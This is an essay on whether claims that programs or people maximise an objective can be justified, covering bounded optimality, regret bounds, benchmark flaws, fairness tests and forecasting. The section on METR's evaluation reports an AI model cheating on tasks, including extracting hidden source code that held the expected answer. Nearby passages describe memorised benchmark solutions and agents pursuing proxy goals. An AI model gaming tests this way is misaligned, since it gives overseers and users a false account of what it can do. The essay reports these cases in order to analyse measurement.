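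Comparing programs doesn't always make the problem easier. The best program for a one-off delivery route, like the best program for a single digit of pi, just prints the answer, which someone has to find first. Comparing programs helps when the designer has more time than the program will have and the decisions resemble one another. For example, a post office can spend a week choosing a program that will then sort millions of letters. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, make a similar point about rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the set of rules with the best overall results. Someone with a rule doesn't need to work out the expected value of each act, but somebody still has to determine which rules are best.

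### Nearly as good, on a faster machine

Since the exact best program is so hard to find, Russell and Subramanian define a weaker property called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has it if there is some fixed number k such that, on a machine k times as fast, the program does at least as well as any program on the original machine. In the worst-case version, the condition is:

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n above some level

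Here kM is the faster machine, n is an environment's complexity, and V* is a program's lowest score across all environments of that complexity.

This lets a designer build a sorter without knowing how long the gaps will be. The designer takes the best programs for known gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and runs them one after another. With the three readers, the sequence is nothing, the quick reader, the quick reader again, and then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, the sequence finishes in 2.75 seconds. If the gaps can be any length up to 10 seconds, it sorts about 55% of letters correctly, compared with 25% for the best program on the original machine.

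But the developer will usually want to make a claim about the machine the program runs on. On the original machine, the sequence takes 11 seconds and never reaches the slow reader's answer, so it sorts only 16% of letters correctly. On the faster machine, running the slow reader alone would sort about 58% correctly. The guarantee is also worth little if k is enormous.

### What a regret bound adds

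A program designed for one distribution of letters may do badly if the letters change. A regret bound can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on which letters arrive. Suppose a post office has ten readers that are all fast enough, and finds out after each letter which of them were right. A standard method gives the readers equal weight at first, picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and then reduces the weight of every reader that was wrong. If it reduces the weights at the right rate, its expected regret after T letters, compared with the best of N readers, is at most:

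√(T × ln N / 2)

For ten readers and 10,000 letters, this is about 107 extra errors. For a million letters it is about 1,073, or roughly one extra error per thousand letters. Unlike a track record, the bound is available before the sorter handles any letters, and it holds even if someone picks the letters to cause errors.

However, the bound compares the sorter only with each of the ten readers. If the best of them misreads 3,000 of the 10,000 letters, the sorter could misread about 3,107, even if an eleventh reader would have misread only 50. The bound also doesn't compare the sorter with rules that combine the ten readers. Suppose half the letters are handwritten, one reader gets all of these right and all the printed ones wrong, and another does the reverse. If the other eight are no better, each reader misreads at least 5,000 letters. The sorter could then misread about 5,107, although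 a rule that used the first reader for handwritten letters and the second for printed ones would misread none.

The post office could add switching rules to the comparison. With a million rules instead of ten readers, the bound rises only from 107 to about 263. But the method keeps a score for each rule, so the computation grows with the number of rules. The post office also still has to think of a good rule.

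This kind of regret also takes the sequence of cases as given. A regret bound for a program that prescribes antibiotics would compare the program with a rule that gave a milder antibiotic to the same patients. If the hospital had followed that rule from the start, fewer of its later patients might have had resistant infections. The comparison leaves out this benefit, just as it leaves out the harm done by traps.

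### Programs that come from training

The designer in Russell and Subramanian's example doesn't need to start with a set of readers, since a program can learn them from examples. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for some kinds of procedure, the value of a sequence of learned readers is, with high probability, within ε + 2ε_q of the value of the best possible sequence. ε is how far each learned reader may fall short of the best one with the same running time, and ε_q is the largest error in the designer's estimate of a reader's accuracy. If these are 0.02 and 0.01, the program is within 0.04 of the best. The estimation error counts twice because it can make the chosen sequence look better than it is and the best sequence look worse than it is.

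The proof requires new letters to come from the same source as the training examples. Russell and Subramanian consider this requirement too restrictive for many agents, because an agent that learns may change the situations it later faces.

Developers of large neural networks usually have no guarantee of this kind. They start with largely random settings and adjust them in many small steps to improve the network's score on a training signal, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly. They stop when the score no longer improves or the budget runs out. Even for a network with only 1,000 settings of 16 bits each, the number of possible configurations has more than 4,800 digits, and training tries very few of them. The result may be excellent, but a high score doesn't prove that no other configuration scores higher. If a developer later trains a network of the same size and speed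 that gets a better score, the earlier one was not the best.

A trained program can be boundedly optimal without pursuing the training signal as a goal, because the score is the designer's measure of the program. For example, a post office can show that its mail sorter is very accurate without assuming that the sorter has goals. Whether the program does pursue the training signal matters when the developer wants to predict what it will do in situations that training didn't cover.

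### The same behaviour from different beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks how much an observer can predict about an agent from its training behaviour alone. It generously assumes that the agent has an internal model that correctly predicts the effects of every decision available in training, and that the agent always chooses the best decision according to that model.

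Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. A helps half of these patients and B helps all. Each treatment also helps a third of the other patients. Overall, B helps 60% of patients and A helps 40%, so the agent prescribes B.

A hospital then wants to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. In training, B helped every patient with healthy blood pressure, but nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond to either treatment once a drug has changed their blood pressure. The training results therefore don't establish that the agent will keep prescribing B. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree about everything in training but disagree about how these patients would respond.

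| Patients | Helped by A | Helped by B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| Taking the second drug, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| Taking the second drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the last set of beliefs would switch to A, and the hospital could not have predicted this from any record of the agent's choices and their results in training. If those beliefs are false, the switch could harm many patients even though the agent is still choosing what it expects to help them most.

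Bellot and colleagues prove that in a case like this, where something fixes a known factor at a known value, an observer can rule out a treatment exactly when the best result it could have, given the training data, is worse than the worst result the other could have. Here B might help 40% to 100% of patients taking the second drug and A might help 20% to 80%, so the observer can't rule out either. If 90% of the training patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B would help at least 90% and A at most 55%, and the observer could rule out A. If the agent learns only that something about its environment has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any choice.

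Prediction becomes harder if the agent's objective is not the one on record. Training might have produced an agent that pursues its own measure of health, which only tended to agree with the recorded one. Without an assumption about how the two measures are related, an observer can predict nothing about new situations. Suppose that at least 90% of patients recorded as healthy are also healthy by the agent's measure. By that measure, B might then be up to 64 percentage points worse than A for patients taking the second drug, compared with at most 40 points if the agent pursues the recorded measure.

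These are limits on what behaviour alone can reveal, and they don't show that any existing system has strange beliefs or goals. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, and a developer who could read its internal model might not have to guess. But good results in training don't by themselves justify claiming that the program will keep maximising the same objective in other environments.

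### Tests that reject correct answers

Even within the environments a developer has tested, a claim about performance depends on the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to compare AI models. In each problem, the model receives a report of a bug in real software, and it passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one problem's tests accepted only repairs containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the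 problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

At least 82 of the 500 problems were therefore flawed. A program that failed these but solved all the others would score 83.6%, while the best published score at the time was 80.9%. A program could score higher by guessing what the hidden tests required. It might also remember this from training, since the problems come from public software that developers often use to train models. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. When GPT-5.2 worked on a problem whose tests required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, it referred in its written reasoning to the software version that had introduced the setting.

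The audit covered problems that a model had struggled with, so the share of flawed problems in the rest of the set is probably lower. Even so, a developer can't infer from the highest score that a program is the best at repairing software, because a few extra points near the top of the scale may reflect memory of the published solutions. Epoch AI, a separate organisation that evaluates models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

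### Whether cheating counts as success

A test can also accept work that it should reject. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibits. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

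| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The attempts are the same in each row, but the highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

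The relevant row depends on the objective. If the objective is to get the highest mark from the scoring program, extracting the answer is an effective way to maximise it. A customer who wants working software would call the same attempt a failure. A developer who reports only the mark has justified a claim about getting a high mark, but most readers will take it as a claim about producing working software.

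METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading systems, based partly on the long-term trend and scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but also that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Fair decisions and good results

Sometimes a measure works as intended but covers only part of what matters. Card and Smith discuss this problem in automated loan decisions. Researchers have proposed several mathematical tests of fairness for such decisions. One requires a lender to approve the same proportion of applicants from each group. Another requires it to approve the same proportion of those in each group who would repay. A lender usually cannot satisfy every test at once, so it has to choose which ones to meet.

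Suppose a bank has 100 younger and 100 older applicants. Each loan that a borrower repays is worth 10 points to that borrower, and each loan that ruins a borrower costs 30. (The figures are invented.)

| Policy | Younger borrowers | Older borrowers | Equal approval? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45 repay, 5 ruined | 45 repay, 5 ruined | Yes | 600 |
| Careless | 30 repay, 20 ruined | 30 repay, 20 ruined | Yes | −600 |
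| Stricter with the young | 38 repay, 2 ruined | 45 repay, 5 ruined | No | 620 |

The careful and careless policies both pass the test of equal approval, although the careful one helps borrowers overall and the careless one harms them. The policy with the highest total fails the test. Effects on other people could change the ranking again. If young borrowers used their loans to start businesses that employed their neighbours, the careful policy might rank above the stricter one.

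Card and Smith argue that all the outcome-based tests they consider count only the people who apply, measure only immediate results, and use one statistic as the only measure of value. Passing one therefore doesn't show that a lender's decisions have the best overall results. They don't claim that any particular test leads to bad results, and they accept that consequences may not be all that matters. A bank could defend equal approval as something it owes to applicants regardless of the overall results, but that wouldn't support a claim that it had maximised anything.

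Some of the tests are also hard to check. A bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Without other evidence, such as results from loans it granted at random, it can't properly compare approval rates between groups among people who would have repaid. An observer also can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair. Bellot and colleagues prove this for a definition that counts a decision as fair if its expected result for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

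### Judging an agent by the resources it had

The mail sorter's program exists before the first letter arrives, so a designer can test it beforehand. Many newer agents work out a plan only after someone gives them a goal. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that nobody can inspect such a plan before the agent starts work. The developer can test only the part of the agent that generates plans, and has no complete list of the situations in which it will generate them.

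Foster suggests that whether an agent decided correctly may have to be judged relative to the information, time and resources it had at the time. An agent that failed to find the cheapest flight might still have acted correctly if it had a minute to search and used it sensibly. This standard is more realistic than demanding the best possible action, but it doesn't define sensible use. If sensible use means that no other program would have used the minute better, the developer again has to search through programs. If it means reaching a set threshold, someone has to justify the threshold.

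The developer also partly chooses the resources. A program that reads medical scans might be the best that could run in one second, but if patients can wait an hour for their results, the developer also needs a reason for the one-second limit. Bounded optimality doesn't provide that reason, because it takes the machine as given. A developer can use it to excuse an agent for what it could not have done in the time, but not to show that the time was adequate.

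Regret bounds are among the more precise standards that Foster considers, but how to establish them for agents that generate plans in open-ended environments is still unsolved. He also proposes enforcing important limits outside the agent, in a small mechanism that is easier to check. For example, a payment system could block any purchase above £500, whatever the agent had planned. The developer could then prove that the agent never spends more than £500 on a flight, but would need other evidence that it had picked the best flight for the money.

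## Do human decision-makers face the same limits?

A developer who can't prove that a program picks the best action might reply that people can't prove this about their own actions either. Jill hasn't examined all 24,000 drugs she could prescribe, and she has no idea how curing John will affect people born in the next century. Few would say that she should therefore leave him untreated. The reply is an argument from parity, which runs as follows:

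1. People can't show that their significant decisions are the best available.
2. Many of those decisions are justified all the same.
3. So a decision can be justified even if nobody can show that it is the best.
4. Machines have the same kinds of limits as people.
5. So a machine's decision can also be justified even if nobody can show that it is the best.

This is a good reason to let a machine act, provided that its decisions have the kind of support that justifies people's decisions, but it doesn't justify claiming that the machine maximises its objective. If Jill said that drug B maximised the welfare of everyone who will ever live, her colleagues would ask how she knew, and she would have no answer. If we treat the program the same way, we will let it prescribe drug B but reject the same claim from its developer.

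Some people and organisations claim to maximise an objective, such as charities that promise to do the most good per pound. Most people seldom make such claims, so one might object that the comparison has little bearing on their decisions. When Jill tells John that a drug is the best thing for him, she probably means that a competent doctor would prescribe it, and she has no written rule for scoring outcomes. A written objective makes a claim easier to check. A hospital that has told its program to maximise cures within a month can count the cures, whereas Jill could always say that she had something else in mind.

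### Problems that are hard for any mind

The fourth premise is most plausible for problems whose difficulty doesn't depend on who is solving them. The health department's 20 measures, for example, have the same number of possible combinations whether a committee or a computer compares them.

Learning has a similar limit. Stenseke illustrates it with a method that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy, which gives eight possible sequences. Any method makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on each of three sequences, two mistakes on each of another three, and three mistakes on the last. If all eight are equally likely, every method gets half its predictions wrong on average. This is a simple case of a "no free lunch" theorem. People and machines can do better only because real weather has patterns, and only if their assumptions suit those patterns.

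Stenseke proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", which holds that human moral thinking and behaviour are limited by what people can feasibly compute. If this is right, a psychological explanation of moral judgement that relies on a calculation no brain could finish is probably wrong, and a moral theory meant to guide people should require only calculations they can carry out. Stenseke adds that some guidance would then produce the best results achievable with a given agent's resources, much as Russell's bounded optimality picks out the best program for a given machine.

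The thesis supports comparing people with machines, but assumes that we can usefully describe human moral thought as computation. Stenseke stresses that any conclusions about human morality are speculative. People may rely on emotions, habits and relationships that his analysis leaves out, and researchers don't agree on which model of computation fits the brain.

The same standard can also require more of a machine than of a person. Suppose John already takes 12 medicines. Any of the 66 possible pairs might interact badly. Jill can't look them all up during a short appointment, but a program with a good database can check them almost instantly. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) argues that computers need not be ethical in the same way as people. A hospital might reasonably accept Jill's quick check of the most likely interactions while expecting the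 program to check every pair.

### An agent with two memory states

Some apparent human errors may be good uses of a small memory. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe option, which earns nothing, and a risky one, which earns 1 point in good times and loses 1 point in bad times. Each round, the times have a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing. The agent never sees its payoffs. It gets one of four signals after each risky choice and none after a safe choice. The most encouraging signal appears 40% of the time in good times and 10% in bad times, and the most discouraging signal has the reverse probabilities. The agent ignores the other two.

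An agent with unlimited memory could keep a full record of the signals. The simplest agent here has only two memory states, "bold" and "cautious". When it is bold, it takes the risky option, and it becomes cautious if it sees the most discouraging signal. When it is cautious, it takes the safe option, and it becomes bold again with probability p in each round.

In good times, the agent leaves the bold state 10% of the time and returns with probability p, so it is bold in p/(p + 0.1) of rounds. In bad times, it is bold in p/(p + 0.4) of rounds. Each kind of time lasts for half the rounds on average, so if we ignore the short periods of adjustment after a change, its average payoff is:

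½ × [p/(p + 0.1) − p/(p + 0.4)]

This is highest when p is 0.2. The agent is then bold in two-thirds of rounds in good times and one-third in bad times, and averages about 0.17 points.

With more memory states, the agent can use a ladder. It plays safe only on the lowest rung, moves up a rung after the most encouraging signal and moves down after the most discouraging one. The same calculation gives these results:

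| Memory states | Best chance per round of leaving the safe option | Rounds with the right choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 67% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 8% | 80% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 89% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 94% | 0.44 |

Even an agent that always knew whether times were good could average a payoff of only 0.5. In simulations that included the periods of adjustment, Halpern and colleagues found average payoffs above 0.15 with two states and above 0.4 with five.

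The two-state agent abandons a profitable option after a single bad sign, then returns to a losing one for no apparent reason. It would earn less on average if it returned more often or less often, although both habits look foolish. Real people may behave somewhat like this. In a contest to predict how people would choose between safe and risky options, the best model combined occasional experiments, a tendency to repeat the last choice and reliance on a small sample of past results, which are similar to the ladder agents' habits.

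The economist Andrea Wilson had earlier studied agents, such as jurors, that make a single decision after a long run of evidence. She worked out the best way to use a given number of memory states and found that the agent should rarely leave the two extreme states. Suppose two jurors have five states each and begin one state apart. Early evidence of innocence moves one juror into the "innocent" extreme and leaves the other just short of it. When later evidence points to guilt, the second juror changes her mind but the first remains in the extreme state, so they disagree after hearing the same evidence.

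These models don't establish that people make the best use of their memories. For a changing environment, Halpern and colleagues prove only that ladder agents approach the ideal payoff as their memories grow, if changes are rare enough. They couldn't identify the best agent with a given number of states. A modeller can also make many odd habits look optimal by choosing the right limit, so someone would have to measure people's memory separately.

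The two-state agent could not justify its own habits either. We found the best value of p from the probabilities of the signals, which the agent has no room to store. Even with that value, it often makes the wrong choice, as the mail sorter does.

### Rules of thumb and the settings that shaped them

People can often rely on simple rules without being able to explain why they work. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has studied one called "take the best". Suppose someone has to guess which of two German cities is larger. She first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether each city has a football team in the top league. If only one does, she picks that city. Otherwise she moves on to the next clue.

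In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 prediction problems. On the data used to set up both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and the simple rule 75%. On new data, the simple rule was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, even though the rule used only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7. Regression did worse on the new data because it had been fitted too closely to chance patterns in the first set.

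The rule does better when there is little data, when the clues largely repeat one another, or when the best clue outweighs all the others combined. If three clues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, the last two can never overturn the first, so ignoring them changes nothing. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the last two together can outweigh the first, so the rule will sometimes pick the wrong city. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love reported in 2018 that methods that gave the weaker clues less weight usually did better than rules that ignored them.

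A rule of thumb therefore has to suit its setting, and people often find rules that do through feedback. A nurse who worries about a newborn usually learns within days whether the baby was ill. After thousands of babies, she has good grounds for trusting her judgement, even if she can't say what she noticed. A new program has no such history, which is a reason to trust it less. But it can also learn from feedback, perhaps on more babies than any nurse will see in her career.

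Neither the nurse nor the program gets such feedback on how today's treatment will affect the baby at the age of 50. Without that feedback, the nurse's experience gives no reason to trust their judgement about these effects, or to trust it more than the program's.

### Forecasts over decades

Few people have made forecasts decades ahead that are precise enough to check. Open Philanthropy, which funds charitable projects, notes that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score. Even when a forecast is precise, the figures needed to check it may no longer exist.

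*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare exception. It uses forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, that various borders would change. The researchers could not score the last of these forecasts until 2022.

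The score for each forecast was the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Topic | Experts' average score | Other forecasters' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
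| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear weapons did clearly better than other educated forecasters but experts on borders did not, although both groups beat a simple rule that gave every case the average rate of change. Accuracy fell on both topics as the forecast period grew longer, and the error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

This is limited evidence of foresight over 25 years. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly, and they say the period was unusually calm. They also note that unexpected disasters can reverse the ranking. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. The experts scored better because no war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had.

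Predicting events is also easier than comparing actions. To choose between signing a treaty and rejecting it, a government needs a forecast for each choice. Suppose each forecast of the risk of war is typically wrong by 5 percentage points, and the two errors are independent. The estimated difference is then typically wrong by about 7 points, so the government couldn't tell whether a treaty that lowers the risk by 2 points helps. A mistake that affected both forecasts equally would cancel out. But Tetlock's participants didn't forecast the effects of particular policies, so their scores don't show how often errors cancel.

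### Forecasts over months

AI systems have recently caught up with strong human forecasters over much shorter periods. The seasonal Metaculus Cup is a public forecasting contest that lasts about four months and has hundreds of entrants, though the people who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world. An AI won the cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the previous cup and an AI came third.

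Metaculus, which runs the cup, also compared a team of AI forecasters with a team of ten human professionals on 99 questions resolved between January and May 2026. The AI team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above). In the second quarter of 2025, an AI team had trailed by about 20 points. Compared individually, though, nine of the ten professionals outscored every AI.

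Another comparison uses ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Systems join the main ranking 50 days after submission, so the ranking can reward skill at forecasting weeks ahead. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving systems with human predictions that are no longer updated. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

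These results make it hard to argue that people predict the next few months better than machines do, but they don't show that either can predict the next 40 years. Short-term accuracy doesn't guarantee long-term accuracy. Weather forecasts, for example, are good for tomorrow but little better than chance after about 15 days. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that researchers have yet to establish how well AI systems forecast the long term or the consequences of a particular decision. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions about the consequences of decisions than on ordinary questions.

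Long-term forecasts are hard to test mainly because someone has to wait for the outcomes. A developer could instead ask a system in 2026 to forecast the 25 years after 1997, but the system has probably read about what happened. For a fair test, the developer would have to remove everything the system knows about events after 1997. People have a thin record of forecasting over decades, and AI systems will have none until someone runs such a test convincingly or waits long enough.

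### One mistake, many copies

Copies of a program may all make the same mistake, even where a group of doctors would make many different ones. Suppose a thousand doctors each see one patient with a particular kind of scan, and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading it. About ten patients will be harmed, and hardly ever more than 25. Now suppose a thousand hospitals each use the same program for one such patient, and there is a 1% chance that the program misreads every scan of this kind. The expected number of patients harmed is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are harmed and a 1% chance that all thousand are.

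If the objective is to minimise the expected number of victims, the doctors and the program do equally well. The program does worse if a thousand simultaneous emergencies would overwhelm the hospitals, making each victim suffer more than if there were only ten. Before treating a rare error as minor, a developer has to consider how many copies of the program would make it at the same time.

Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If each of five doctors independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of them will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If a program has the same 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of five identical copies will still be wrong 10% of the time, because they all make the same mistakes. If the program includes randomness, its copies can give different answers, but a vote among them removes only the random part of the error.

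The same is true of averaging forecasts. If n forecasters have typical errors of size s, and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, the typical error of their average is:

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With 100 forecasters and a typical error of 10 points each, the average is typically wrong by 1 point if their errors are independent and by about 7 if the correlation is 0.5. If they all make the same error, averaging doesn't help. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging people's forecasts helped most over 25 years, perhaps because many of the differences between those forecasts were random.

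Human errors aren't fully independent either. Doctors read the same textbooks and may follow the same mistaken guideline for years. Leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which some experts consider a single large error shared by all of them. A developer may be able to correct every copy of a program in one day, whereas a medical authority has to persuade thousands of doctors to change their habits. Humans and programs therefore differ in the degree to which their errors are correlated, and how much this matters depends on how quickly someone would notice the error.

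### Running the same choice again

A tester can have a program choose John's drug as many times as she likes, each time with no memory of him, but Jill can't choose again as though she had never seen him. The tester can also change one detail in John's file, such as his age, and see whether the program's recommendation changes. Forecasting companies already do something similar, according to Hindustan Times. They wipe a system's memory, give it a snapshot of old data, and see how different instructions would have altered its predictions.

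This lets a developer collect more evidence about a program's choices than anyone could collect about a doctor's. But running the program a thousand times on John's file shows only what it would recommend, not how John would have fared on another drug. And if the developer tries a hundred versions on the same old cases and keeps the one with the best score, the optimiser's curse applies, so she should expect that version to do less well on new cases.

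According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test AI forecasts of a decision's effects. Researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on, then compare the outcome with the forecast. This directly tests the kind of prediction needed to claim that an action maximises an objective. But the game is a small world with fixed rules, and an AI that accurately predicts the effects of a decision in Freeciv may still be wrong about those of a real treaty.

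The parity argument is a weaker excuse for errors that are easy to find by testing. If a program recommends the wrong dose whenever a patient's weight is in pounds, its developer can't excuse this by saying that doctors make mistakes too, because a few minutes of testing would have revealed the error.

### Who gets the excuse?

People often excuse a bad decision because the person who made it lacked time or information. Stenseke suggests using the Moral Tractability Thesis to judge such cases. If someone with the agent's time, memory and knowledge could reasonably be expected to solve the problem, and the agent lacked nothing needed to solve it, there are grounds for holding the agent responsible.

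Suppose Jill misses a rare interaction between two drugs at four in the morning, with ten minutes to save a patient. Most people would excuse her, though they might blame the hospital for making her work all night. Now suppose that a program misses the same interaction because its developer gave it a small database to save money. People disagree about whether a machine can deserve blame. If it can't, there is nobody in Jill's position to excuse, and the developer is more like the hospital, because he had months to decide what data to include and could predict that the program would be used for thousands of patients with unusual combinations of drugs.

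The developer can still have an excuse. A larger database wouldn't have helped if no researcher had ever reported the interaction, and he may have tested the program as carefully as anyone could. Similarly, a medical school isn't to blame for every mistake its graduates make. If the developer tested the program only on adults and a hospital then uses it on children, the hospital takes on much of the responsibility.

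Someone can be blameless without having grounds for saying that an act was the best, like Feldman's young man who followed his rabbi's advice. A court that excuses the developer has decided that he took reasonable care, so he can't cite its decision as evidence that the program gave the patient the best drug.
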